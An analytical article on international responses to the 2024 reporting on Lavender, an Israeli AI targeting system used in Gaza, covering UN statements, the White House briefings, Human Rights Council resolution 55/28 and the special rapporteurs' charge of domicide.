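# International reactions to the Lavender report: the UN, the United States and human rights organisations

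## What was reported about Lavender, and how Israel answered

Lavender is an Israeli military computer system. According to intelligence officers who used it, it rates people in the Gaza Strip by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) describe it as a database that helps analysts compare intelligence sources. Its name became public on 3 April 2024, when the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language sister site, Local Call. The war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 had then been going on for six months. Officials at the UN and in Washington responded to the investigation within two days.

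The UN reactions came from offices with different standing. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, is the UN's chief administrator and public voice, but he cannot order a state to do anything. The Human Rights Council consists of 47 states elected by the General Assembly. The Council's resolutions carry political weight but are not legally binding. Special rapporteurs are unpaid independent experts whom the Council appoints to report on a theme or a country, and they do not speak for the UN as a whole.

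### The report of 3 April 2024

+972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024) rests mainly on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved with AI tools for choosing targets. The Guardian based its story on the same testimony, which +972 had shared with it (Fortune, 2024), so its story is not independent confirmation.

In earlier wars, the officers said, the army reserved the term "human target" for senior commanders, whom it might kill at home even with civilians present. An analyst had to show that the person held that rank, find their house and phone number, and establish when they were home. After 7 October the army extended the category to every member of Hamas's military wing. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, far too many for analysts to work through by hand.

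Lavender automated much of that work. Military staff fed it information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It learned which characteristics these members tended to share, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave nearly everyone a rating from 1 to 100, and anyone above a threshold became a potential target.

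Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior. One of them, a senior officer whom Abraham calls B., described this as a peak. The number changed with the threshold, and B. said the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when targets ran short. When officers defined a "Hamas operative" more broadly, the system began to return police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry whom the source did not regard as militants. A system trained on such people would tend to pick out others who communicate as civilians do.

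About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it had been right about 90% of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. The sources said that for junior targets, the only human check left before the assessment of civilian harm was to confirm that the person was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their military wings. The widely quoted figure of about 20 seconds for this check comes from one officer, B., describing their own practice.

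Two other systems are often mentioned with Lavender, and official statements have sometimes blurred the differences between them. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) lists buildings and other structures to attack, whereas Lavender concerns people. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, a release on the military's digital tools, describes Where's Daddy? as a tool that purports to determine when a target is in a particular place, often the presumed family home. All three are decision-support systems. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* makes explicit that none of them is an autonomous weapon system, meaning one that selects and attacks targets by itself once someone has switched it on. Human rights organisations would later argue over whether a person's formal approval is an adequate safeguard.

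The officers said that the army preferred to strike marked men at home, usually at night, because surveillance could link each of them to a house more easily than to a military position. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives, to save the expensive ones. Two said that in the first weeks the army allowed a fixed number of civilian deaths for each junior operative, up to 15 according to one and up to 20 according to the other. Sources said that the army accepted more than 100 civilian deaths per target for some senior commanders.

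These accounts are not fully consistent. One officer, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, yet the blanket approval of Lavender's lists reportedly came about two weeks into the war. B. remembered an allowance of 15 in the first week, then five, then a higher number again, while a third officer, A., recalled 20 as the policy for most of A.'s service. People working in different rooms under changing orders might well remember such things differently. But the figures describe what particular officers experienced in particular weeks, and many later statements quoted them as if they were fixed settings in the system.

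### The rules at stake

International humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, includes the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, which can include choosing a different weapon or a different time.

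Being junior or at home does not make a Hamas fighter immune from attack. The IDF says this, and so did A., who called the killing of Hamas soldiers "clearly permitted". The officers' account raises other legal problems. If nobody checked whether a marked man was a fighter, the army neglected precautions and risked breaching the principle of distinction. Attacking him at home in bed means the proportionality assessment must include his family and neighbours. A fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths, applied regardless of the man's importance, would replace that assessment with a quota.

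### What a 10% error rate would mean

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700. According to a post from the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, Lavender may therefore have misidentified thousands of civilians.

Multiplying 37,000 by 10% is legitimate, because the 10% is the share of marked people who turned out not to belong to the group. But the result assumes that the rate in the sample held for the whole list. If the staff had checked 300 names, for instance, sampling error alone would give a 95% interval of about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The moving threshold matters more. Lowering it adds people who resemble known militants less closely, and mistakes should be more common among them. If the staff drew their sample under a stricter threshold than the one that produced 37,000 names, 3,700 is too low.

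The number of errors found also depended on how the army defined affiliation with Hamas, which the staff checked using the army's own intelligence. Anyone who considers civil defence workers civilians would find more errors in the same sample.

Even if the figure of 3,700 were precise, it would be a count of names on a list, not of wrongful deaths. The army did not strike everyone Lavender marked. Sources said that it passed over junior targets in high-rise buildings, where a strike would have required an expensive bomb, and that the limits on civilian deaths ruled out other strikes. In some cases the bomb hit the house while the target was elsewhere. The figure also excludes people killed alongside correctly identified fighters. Whether those deaths were lawful depends on what the commander expected and what the strike was meant to achieve.

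The civilian allowance was a ceiling for a single strike, and cannot have been the typical result across the list. Fifteen civilian deaths for each of the 37,000 people on it would total 555,000, about a quarter of Gaza's population. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths in the whole war by February 2026 (Ben Daniel, 2026, *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*).

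### Israel's answer

The Washington Times (2024) reported that the IDF issued a denial on the evening of 3 April. In its full reply to the Guardian, the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies "terrorist operatives" or "tries to predict" who belongs to a terrorist group. It said the "system" the newspaper asked about was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. According to the IDF, analysts had to verify every target independently, and commanders assessed civilian harm for each strike, not by category. It also said that unguided bombs were standard equipment in developed militaries, that aircraft systems made them precise, and that the clear majority of munitions were guided. The IDF said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

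The reply did not mention Lavender by name. Four days later, according to UPI (2024), the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani defended using Lavender to collect and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets.

The IDF followed with a longer paper, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, dated 18 June 2024. The current version was updated on 19 October 2026, so some of its wording may date from after 2024. In it, the IDF (2024) names both Lavender and Habsora. It says that Habsora "suggests" to an analyst which physical objects to examine more closely, and that Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence and connects data points about members of armed groups in Gaza. According to the IDF, using Lavender "complements existing processes for identifying terror operatives", but a person's presence in the database is not sufficient grounds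 for an attack. An analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike.

The two Israeli texts are compatible but differ in emphasis. In its April reply, Israel denied that AI identifies operatives. In the later paper, the IDF accepts that Lavender helps people identify them, but denies that it does so alone or selects anyone for attack. Much depends on what "identify" means. If only an analyst can "identify" a target, then by definition no software does, however heavily the analyst relies on it.

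The denial that any system "tries to predict" membership is harder to reconcile with what Israeli officers had already said in public. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, of which +972 Magazine obtained footage, the head of the AI centre in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the officer said, adding that people make the decisions. In November 2023, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, the IDF also acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace". These statements make it likely that the military had software that rated people by their resemblance to known militants, which is the part of Abraham's account that the April reply contradicts most directly. They do not confirm the 20 seconds or the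 allowance of 15.

On the treatment of marked people, the IDF sets out what its procedures require and forbid, while the officers described what they did in the autumn of 2023. The officers said that the army itself had authorised the shortcut after checking the sample, so their account directly conflicts with the IDF's and does not merely describe practice drifting away from the rules. The IDF paper contains nothing that would resolve the conflict, such as an error rate, a threshold or the time analysts spent on each name. The IDF does say that it regularly updates the database and verifies its data. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

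### Later reporting

The most substantial reporting from outside +972 and the Guardian was Dwoskin's (2024) Washington Post investigation of the military's AI programme, *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*. It came out at the end of 2024 and dealt mainly with the Gospel. In the version the NZ Herald carried, two people familiar with the operation said the military used AI to refill its bank of targets quickly so that the bombing could continue without a break. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary, Dwoskin also found that senior officers had argued over the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether the AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny. These findings support the general picture of fast targeting and internal worry about checking, but they do not confirm Lavender's 37,000 names or its error rate.

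In September 2026 Abraham returned to the subject with *NAZA*, a documentary made with Rachel Szor and produced by the Guardian and James Wilson. The title is the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026) say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, compared with six sources earlier. The film adds less independent support than readers might expect from the number, because these soldiers are also anonymous, the same journalist interviewed them, and some of their testimony had already appeared in the earlier investigations. The directors conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional, which is a much larger claim than any about how Lavender worked.

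When the Guardian put the film online on 7 December, i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) reported that the IDF disputed its allegations. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* had earlier carried a more specific objection, that calculating collateral damage is not in itself evidence of targeting civilians and that Abraham's own 2024 report had described that calculation as a condition for bombing. This is correct, since B. had said that permission to strike was "subject to an examination of collateral damage". The objection does not settle how high the army set its limits on collateral damage or how reliable its estimates were, which the newspaper itself called the more consequential questions.

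Other work from 2026 interprets the reported facts more than it adds to them. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview on the German site netzpolitik.org, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis that finds Lavender violates humanitarian law. Ben Daniel, writing in +972, argues that AI supplied the targets Israel's leaders were demanding. According to a later Israeli press account, the chief of staff told the prime minister two days into the war that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November 2023, the army said it had struck 15,000.

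## The first official responses: Guterres, the Human Rights Council and the White House

Journalists asked officials in Washington and New York about the Lavender report the day after it came out. Earlier that week, Israeli strikes had killed seven aid workers in a convoy of the charity World Central Kitchen, and their deaths dominated the news from Gaza. One of the seven was a citizen of both the United States and Canada. Much of what officials said in those days about investigations and changes to Israeli procedures concerned the convoy, though it can easily be mistaken for a response to the Lavender report.

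### Three answers from the White House

President Joe Biden telephoned Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, on 4 April. That afternoon John Kirby, the White House's national security communications adviser, confirmed to reporters that the strike on the convoy had prompted the call, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2024). Kirby said Biden had told Netanyahu that Israel must take "specific, concrete, and measurable steps" on civilian harm, humanitarian suffering and the safety of aid workers, and that US policy on Gaza would depend on what Israel did. When reporters pressed for details, Kirby spoke of more border crossings, more aid trucks and better protection for civilians, particularly aid workers. He would not say whether Biden had threatened to withhold weapons, and he did not mention AI in his account of the half-hour call.

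Later in the briefing, a reporter identified in the transcript only as Nadia raised Lavender by name, describing a program with 20 seconds of human supervision. She asked whether the White House knew of it and whether it believed AI could be used in this way. Kirby replied, "I'm not aware of it," and promised to get back to her. The article was a day old, and Kirby's unfamiliarity with it is not evidence of what US intelligence agencies knew about the system.

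Kirby also told CNN that day that the United States was looking into the report and had not verified its content, according to Al Arabiya's *US looking into report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*. The interview probably followed the briefing, because in it Kirby answered questions about Israel's reported decision to open the Erez crossing into Gaza, whereas at the briefing he was still waiting for an Israeli announcement.

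On 5 April the same reporter raised the subject again in a telephone briefing, this time asking whether the administration would seek an investigation into how the IDF was using AI. According to the White House transcript, Kirby said he wished he had more information but did not. "We're still looking at that — that report," he said, and turned to her other question, about the hostages.

Within a day, Kirby went from not knowing about the report to having people look at it. He never said who was looking or what they were checking, so they could have been doing anything from reading the article to questioning the Israeli military. He also left the reporter's policy question unanswered. A government can have a view on whether an army may use AI with 20 seconds of human review without knowing whether Israel did it.

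On 5 April, just after Israel published its investigation of the convoy strike, Kirby also said the United States had "no plans" to conduct a separate one. He reserved judgment on Andrés's call for an investigation independent of the Israeli government until officials had studied Israel's findings. These answers suggest that the White House, which was not planning to investigate the killing of an American, was unlikely to investigate a targeting system because of a press report, though Kirby did not rule that out.

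A reporter from KAN, Israel's public broadcaster, asked whether American representatives would sit in Israeli control rooms to check that new protections for aid workers were working. Kirby said there was "no intention to put Americans in the decision-making loop" because Israel was a sovereign country that ran its own operations. He was ruling out future monitors, not discussing AI, and he did not deny that the United States helped Israel with intelligence.

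That help later became an issue in Congress. In a letter from late 2024, members of the U.S. House of Representatives wrote that American special operations and intelligence personnel had "participated in the locating of individuals for targeting purposes in Gaza" without congressional approval. This does not contradict Kirby, since one country can help find a person while another decides whether to strike. But if the members were right, Americans were more closely involved in Israeli targeting than a listener might think from his answer. The passage does not connect the personnel's work with Lavender.

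Congressional pressure in April 2024 was mainly a response to the convoy strike. The Intercept (2024) reported that the strike prompted 40 members, including the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi, to call for a halt to weapons transfers to Israel. In another letter, members of the U.S. House of Representatives listed Israel's "policies regarding civilian harm and military targeting" among their concerns and asked how far the State and Defense Departments had been able to contribute to US policy. The term "military targeting" covers much more than AI.

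The Intercept also quoted Kirby as saying that the administration had not found Israel in violation of international humanitarian law in any incident. This cannot be treated as a judgment on Lavender, because Kirby also said that the US government had not verified the report.

Under pressure from Biden, Israel announced that it would open the Erez crossing and the port of Ashdod for aid. Opening the State Department's briefing on 8 April, the spokesman Matthew Miller welcomed "a number of initial positive steps" (Rev, *Department of State Daily Press Briefing 4/08/24*, 2024). It is unclear whether Kirby ever gave the answer he had promised on Lavender. The administration may have examined the report and kept its conclusions private.

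### What Guterres said, and what the principle rules out

Stéphane Dujarric, spokesman for Secretary-General António Guterres, gave the UN's first response. Asked about the reports on 4 April, he said the UN had "no way of verifying them", according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Safak. But he called them "very clear illustrations" of concerns Guterres had already raised, and another reason for states to agree on safeguards for such technology.

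Guterres spoke the next day to mark six months of war. The United Nations' full text, *Secretary-General's Press Encounter on Gaza*, deals mostly with hunger, aid and the need for a ceasefire, but four sentences concern AI. Guterres said he was "deeply troubled by reports" that Israel's bombing campaign used AI "as a tool in the identification of targets", particularly in crowded neighbourhoods, "resulting in a high level of civilian casualties". He said that where the lives of whole families are at stake, "no part" of the decision should be "delegated to the cold calculation of algorithms". He recalled his earlier warnings about weaponising AI and reducing the role of human agency. He said AI should benefit the world, not contribute to war "on an industrial level, blurring accountability".

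Guterres did not name Lavender. His remarks came a day after Dujarric's answer, so they almost certainly referred to it, but they apply equally well to the Gospel, the system that lists buildings. The IDF had acknowledged in November 2023 that it used automatic tools to produce targets quickly, so Guterres did not need the six officers' testimony to say that AI helped identify targets.

The phrase about civilian casualties is harder to support, and it is ambiguous. If it means that the casualties resulted from the bombing campaign, few people would dispute it. If it means that they resulted from the use of AI, Guterres was repeating a causal claim that is hard to test, because one would have to know how the army would have fought without the software. It might have bombed just as heavily on worse information, or it might have run out of approved targets and slowed down, which critics of the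 systems think more likely. Guterres presented no evidence on the point and attributed the whole matter to "reports".

His principle does not depend on those reports, but its scope is unclear. Taken literally, "no part" of a lethal decision would exclude any algorithm that contributes to one, even Lavender as Israel describes it, a database that connects pieces of intelligence for an analyst. The word "delegated" allows a narrower reading, under which an analyst could use a search result as a lead and then examine the evidence, because that delegates very little. The principle would still apply to an officer who approves a name after confirming only that it belongs to a man, since the officer has delegated the judgment that matters.

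The speech supports both readings. Guterres was troubled by AI as a "tool", which suggests the broad reading. But his warning about reducing human agency makes most sense if people can use AI and still keep enough agency. Dujarric's call for safeguards also suggests this narrower reading, since governments would only need safeguards if they kept using the technology.

Guterres's wider record also supports the narrower reading. In *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief from July 2023, he asked states to ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. In September 2025 he told the Security Council that humans must keep authority over life-and-death decisions and that military uses of AI must comply with international law. The second demand suggests he thinks some military uses of AI can be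 lawful.

On this reading, however, the principle does little to settle the argument over Lavender, because Israel also says that people make the decisions. Applying Guterres's standard would require a test for when relying on a system becomes delegating to it, which he did not offer on 5 April. Such a test might set how much of the underlying intelligence an analyst must see, for example, or consider how often analysts reject the software's suggestions.

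His remark about accountability also raises the problem of establishing who is at fault. The law does not excuse a commander because a computer suggested the target. But when a strike kills the wrong person, the error may lie in the training data, in the threshold someone chose that day or in the analyst's hurried check. Each person involved can blame another stage, so an investigator needs records from every stage.

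In the same speech, Guterres called for "independent investigations", though not into AI. He made the call after discussing the World Central Kitchen killings, where he said the essential problem was the military strategy and procedures that let such mistakes multiply. When a reporter asked how the UN could promote an investigation, he answered that it could work only with Israel's cooperation. He added that 196 humanitarian workers had died in the war, "and we want to know why each one of them was killed". The "procedures" he wanted changed could include targeting software, but he did not make that connection.

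### Resolution 55/28

In Geneva, also on 5 April, the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 55/28, which called for an immediate ceasefire and asked all states to stop supplying Israel with arms. The vote was 28 to 6, with 13 abstentions. Pakistan introduced the text for the Organization of Islamic Cooperation, a group of mostly Muslim-majority states, and the sponsors also included Bolivia, Cuba and the State of Palestine. *Human Rights Council calls for an end to arms transfers to Israel* (Scannella, 2024), written for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, notes that the resolution was the Council's first action on Gaza since 7 October 2023.

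In paragraph 28 of *Human rights situation in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, including East Jerusalem* (2024), the UN Human Rights Council condemned Israel's use of explosive weapons with wide-area effects in populated parts of Gaza. In the same sentence it condemned the use of AI "to aid military decision-making" where this "may contribute" to international crimes.

The Council did not name any system. The words "by Israel" refer to the use of explosive weapons, but in a resolution about Israel's conduct, the sponsors clearly meant Israel's AI as well. The Council said that AI "may contribute" to crimes but did not find that it had. The clause covers software that only aids a decision, so it would still apply to Lavender if Israel gave an assurance that humans decide. This makes the Council's wording broader than the narrower reading of Guterres's principle.

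The clause predates the Lavender report and was not a response to it. It appears word for word as paragraph 27 of the sponsors' draft, in a UN Human Rights Council document dated 26 March, eight days before +972 Magazine published its investigation. Its paragraph number changed because the sponsors later inserted a paragraph warning against a large military operation in Rafah, the city in southern Gaza where more than a million displaced people had taken refuge. The sponsors may have been thinking of what the IDF and the press had said about AI targeting in late 2023, but Pakistan's representative did not mention AI when introducing the text.

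The sponsors substantially changed other parts of the draft. They dropped a condemnation of Israeli actions that "may amount to ethnic cleansing". They also removed "possible genocide" from a list of reported violations and referred instead to the International Court of Justice's order of January 2024. The draft had stated outright that Israel could not invoke self-defence against territory it occupies, but the final text relies on the Court's 2004 opinion about Israel's separation wall. An even earlier version had stronger language on arms transfers, and Scannella reports that the European Union asked for some of it to be removed.

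The later paragraphs changed less. The sponsors kept the request for the Commission of Inquiry, the Council's standing investigative body on Israel and the Palestinian territories, to report on arms transfers to Israel. They added a request for the UN human rights office to send more staff to document violations. The AI clause stayed the same throughout the revisions.

Delegates seem to have paid little attention to paragraph 28, on military AI. The UN Human Rights Council's *Summary record of the 56th meeting* (2024) covers the speeches for and against the resolution, made two days after the Lavender report, and records no speaker mentioning AI. Some delegates did single out other passages they disliked. Luxembourg and Finland both voted in favour, but Luxembourg dissociated itself from the paragraph on arms exports and Finland set out its own view on self-defence. No state dissociated itself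 from paragraph 28. The 28 votes in favour show support for the resolution as a whole, but they are weak evidence that each state had a considered position on military AI.

The same caution applies to the votes against, which came from Argentina, Bulgaria, Germany, Malawi, Paraguay and the United States. The US representative, Michèle Taylor, had asked for the vote. She told the Council that Israel "had not done enough to mitigate the harm caused to civilians", but objected that the text did not specifically condemn the Hamas attacks of 7 October, did not distinguish between hostages and detainees, and drew conclusions about the conduct of the war "without sufficient evidence". The last objection could cover the AI clause, but Taylor did not say that it did. Her vote therefore cannot be taken as an American defence of AI targeting, on which Kirby declined to comment the same day.

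Germany complained that the text did not mention Hamas and that it denied Israel the right to defend itself. It also argued that accusations such as the deliberate targeting of civilians needed to be investigated, and that the Council should not prejudge the result. The Netherlands, which abstained, objected to language that pre-empted judicial investigations. France also abstained, partly because the text referred to genocide before any competent court had made such a finding. These objections to treating allegations as established applied less to the AI clause, which used the word "may", than to much of the resolution.

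Israel is not a member of the Council and had no vote. Its ambassador, Meirav Eilon Shahar, said a vote for the resolution would "legitimize Palestinian terrorism". She argued that the text would stop states from arming Israel while leaving them free to arm Hamas, and that it equated Israeli hostages with Hamas prisoners. She did not address AI or the Lavender report. The UN News story *Gaza* also quotes her as telling journalists that the Council could not even condemn the murder of more than 1,200 of her people.

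Eilon Shahar was right that the arms embargo applied only to Israel and that the text never named Hamas. But the Council did condemn "the targeting of civilians, including on 7 October 2023" and rocket fire into Israel, and it demanded the hostages' immediate release.

The Council did not order an inquiry under the AI clause. It asked states not to export surveillance technology if they had reasonable grounds to suspect that the buyer might use it to violate human rights, which could affect the supply of data to a system like Lavender. It also asked the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to report on how states carried out the resolution. The Commission of Inquiry's new assignment, due in mid-2025, included tracing who had supplied "dual use" items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses, and examining the legal consequences. The Council did not specifically instruct the Commission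 to examine how Israel's AI systems chose targets.

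## The UN special rapporteurs and the charge of domicide

The Human Rights Council had said only that AI "may contribute" to crimes. Special rapporteurs, whom the Council appoints but does not control, made more specific accusations. The first came from Ben Saul, the special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism, within about a day of the Lavender report.

### Saul and the civilian allowance

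Saul wrote on social media that, if the report was accurate, Israel had committed a war crime in "many" of its strikes on Gaza, because the attacks were disproportionate. Dawn's *Israel could be committing war crimes of ‘disproportionate attacks’ with AI system* (2024) notes that he was responding to the reported allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. Because his accusation concerns that allowance, it would hold even if Lavender had identified every man correctly, or if analysts had found them all by hand.

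Commanders must judge the proportionality of each attack separately, because the expected civilian harm and the expected military advantage both vary. Killing a man who is about to fire a rocket brings a greater military advantage than killing one who guards a storeroom. A standing allowance for civilian deaths sets the acceptable harm before anyone has assessed the advantage of killing a particular target. Under a limit of 15, a commander could strike the storeroom guard while expecting to kill 14 civilians, although the law might forbid the strike even if he expected to kill only three.

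A numerical limit on civilian deaths can be lawful. An army can use one to decide which strikes need a senior officer's approval and still require commanders to weigh every strike below it. The officers described looser controls. According to +972 Magazine, the army had not previously authorised any civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants, and it now relied on automated software that miscounted the civilians in each house. If that is right, commanders were comparing an unreliable estimate of the harm with a standard value for the target.

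Even so, Saul's claim about "many" strikes would need evidence about individual strikes. Under the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's governing treaty, the attacker must have known that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". A strike on a fighter who was alone in a house could be lawful even under the same allowance for civilian deaths. The allowance would show that the army had a policy likely to produce disproportionate attacks, but not which attacks were disproportionate.

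Israel accepts the rule that Saul applied. The IDF says its procedures require an assessment of "each specific strike, and not categorically", using all reasonably available information. This does not fully answer the officers. An officer could estimate the number of civilians in a particular house, confirm that it was below 15 and call that an individual assessment, without asking whether killing the targeted man justified that many deaths. The IDF's paper does not mention numerical limits.

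Saul later spoke without the condition. UN Geneva's *OHCHR Press Conference* (2024) records that in December 2024 he included disproportionate attacks among violations that were "well documented". He was describing 14 months of war, so his remark does not confirm the allowances.

### The statement of 15 April 2024

On 15 April, the UN published a joint statement by five other rapporteurs. They were Balakrishnan Rajagopal (housing), Francesca Albanese (the occupied Palestinian territory), Reem Alsalem (violence against women and girls), Michael Fakhri (food) and Paula Gaviria Betancur (internally displaced people). None of their mandates deals specifically with weapons or military technology.

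The rapporteurs made their main accusation unconditionally, saying that the systematic and widespread destruction of housing, services and infrastructure was "a crime against humanity, a domicide", as well as war crimes and acts of genocide. They relied on a recent report by Albanese for the charge of genocide. They cited Israeli officials who had joined calls for Palestinians to leave and for Israelis to settle in Gaza as evidence of Israel's intent. They also cited former US officials' enthusiasm for "Gaza beachfront" property, which is poor evidence of Israel's intent.

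They were more careful about AI, saying that, "if proven true", the revelations about the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, combined with reduced human checks, "contribute to explaining" the number of deaths and destroyed homes. But the press release opens by linking the "purported" use of AI directly to an "unprecedented toll", and UN News' *News in Brief 15 April 2024* (2024) led with that version. The summary kept the word "alleged" but left out "if proven true".

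The rapporteurs also called for a "reparative approach" to rebuilding Gaza. They placed legal and moral responsibility on Israel and on the countries that gave it military, material or political support. The legal claim is too broad, since a state is generally responsible for helping another break the law only if it does so knowingly, and political support alone would rarely count as such help.

The rapporteurs based both the charge of domicide and the demand for reparations on evidence about destroyed buildings, so they could have made them without the Lavender report.

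### What domicide means in law

Domicide is not a separate crime under international law, though Rajagopal had been trying to make it one since before the war. He took the word from earlier scholars, who used it for the massive and deliberate destruction of homes to cause suffering. *The right to adequate housing during violent conflict* (Rajagopal, 2022), a report to the General Assembly, widened the term to include systematic violations of housing rights. On his view, an army can commit domicide without damaging a building, for instance by cutting off water until the residents leave.

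Rajagopal argued that prosecutors could already charge the destruction of homes under existing law. The Nuremberg tribunal convicted the German general Alfred Jodl in part for ordering the evacuation of northern Norway and the burning of its houses. Depending on the facts, destroying homes can be a war crime, a crime against humanity such as persecution or forcible transfer, or a means of genocide. Rajagopal wanted a separate crime because he thought courts neglected economic and social rights. His preliminary definition required that the destruction or denial of housing violate international law and form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians.

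Rajagopal had applied the term domicide to Gaza by November 2023, five months before the Lavender report. TRENDS MENA reported that he also called Hamas's indiscriminate rocket fire a war crime. In March 2024, he told the Human Rights Council that his proposal "has not seen adequate response" (UN, 2024). Six weeks later, the rapporteurs used the phrase "a crime against humanity, a domicide", which could easily have led readers to think that states had accepted his proposal.

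They had not, and Rajagopal (2026) was still asking them to in *Domicide*. His definition had also become less consistent. One passage of the 2026 report defines domicide as the "widespread or systematic" destruction of housing and essential infrastructure, while others require that the destruction also be "deliberate". Without the requirement of intent, the term could cover the combined result of many individually lawful strikes.

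In 2022 Rajagopal listed two situations in which housing loses its protection: when only combatants use it, and when it has become a military objective. He did not list the situation the Lavender officers described, a fighter at home with his family, where a strike could still be lawful if it was proportionate. Thousands of ruined homes could therefore be the result of lawful strikes, disproportionate strikes or a deliberate campaign against housing. The number of ruined homes cannot prove a deliberate campaign, which is the only one of the three that clearly fits the charge of domicide.

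### The death toll and the first six weeks

The rapporteurs used timing to connect AI with the deaths. They said that more than 15,000 deaths, "almost half of all civilian deaths so far", occurred in the first six weeks, when the army seemed to rely heavily on AI to choose targets. They also said that more than 33,000 people had been killed in total. Fifteen thousand is about 45% of 33,000, so they had evidently treated everyone killed as a civilian. Gaza's Health Ministry does not count civilians and fighters separately. +972 Magazine, using the ministry's data, had correctly described the 15,000 as almost half of "the death toll".

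The error affects the number of civilian deaths more than the proportion that occurred in the first six weeks. If civilians made up the same share of the dead throughout, those weeks would account for about 45% of civilian deaths, whatever that share was. Defenders of Israel's campaign have argued that the civilian share fell after the ground invasion. If they are right, the early weeks account for a larger proportion of civilian deaths than the rapporteurs said.

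Later data suggest that most of the dead were civilians. Gulf Times reported on a study in The Lancet Global Health that estimated more than 75,000 violent deaths in the first 15 months, compared with the 49,000 officials had announced at the time. Women, children and elderly people made up 56.2% of the estimated deaths. Since many of the remaining men must also have been civilians, the true civilian share is probably higher. Rajagopal cites Israeli military intelligence data, reported by +972, as showing that at least 83% of those killed up to May 2025 were civilians. Common Dreams' *After 2 Years of Denial, IDF Confirms 70,000+ Killed in Gaza* summarises Israeli media reports that the IDF has since accepted that more than 70,000 Palestinians died, though this total does not establish how many were fighters.

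Deaths were concentrated in the early weeks, averaging roughly 310 a day until the ceasefire of 24 November 2023 and about 125 a day from then until the rapporteurs' statement. But in those early weeks the army had also widened its targets, loosened its rules and bombed intensely.

The total number of deaths is the number of strikes multiplied by the average number of people killed per strike. Targeting software mainly increases the number of strikes, by supplying more names and buildings to target. *Expedient or Reckless* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who argue that "target expansion, not refinement" is the purpose of such systems. Looser rules and larger bombs mainly increase the number killed per strike. Because the two effects multiply, a weekly death toll cannot show how many deaths were due to AI. Working that out would require records of how the army found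 each target, which rules applied and whom the strike killed.

Lavender also cannot be the main explanation for the destruction in the first days of the war. According to Rajagopal's 2026 report, Israel dropped about 6,000 bombs between 7 and 12 October 2023 and destroyed more than 12,600 homes, or about 2.7% of Gaza's housing. The blanket approval of Lavender's lists came more than a week later. The army may have drawn some of the earlier targets from the Gospel, which it had used since 2021, or from lists it had prepared before the war.

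Other investigators explained the harm without relying on AI. Airwars, a British group that tracks civilian harm, documented 606 incidents in October 2023 in which at least 5,139 civilians reportedly died, an average of more than eight per incident. Its *Patterns of harm analysis* describes more intense damage and a higher tolerance for civilian harm than its researchers had seen before. In June 2024 the UN human rights office examined strikes with heavy explosive weapons in populated areas and concluded that the IDF may have repeatedly violated fundamental principles of the laws of war (UN Geneva, *OHCHR*, 2024). AI could have helped to produce the targets in both cases, but the findings do not depend on whether it did.

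### Destroyed homes and the Gospel

The rapporteurs' figures for physical damage are better supported. They cited a World Bank, UN and EU estimate of $18.5 billion in damage, equal to 97% of the combined annual economic output of Gaza and the West Bank. Housing accounted for 72% of the total, or about $13.3 billion, and other civilian infrastructure for 19%. Between 60% and 70% of Gaza's homes were damaged or destroyed, and up to 84% of those in the north. These figures cannot show which strikes were unlawful or whether software had suggested the targets.

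Ruined buildings are more direct evidence about the Gospel AI system than about Lavender, because Lavender contributes to the destruction of a house only when the army bombs a marked man inside it.

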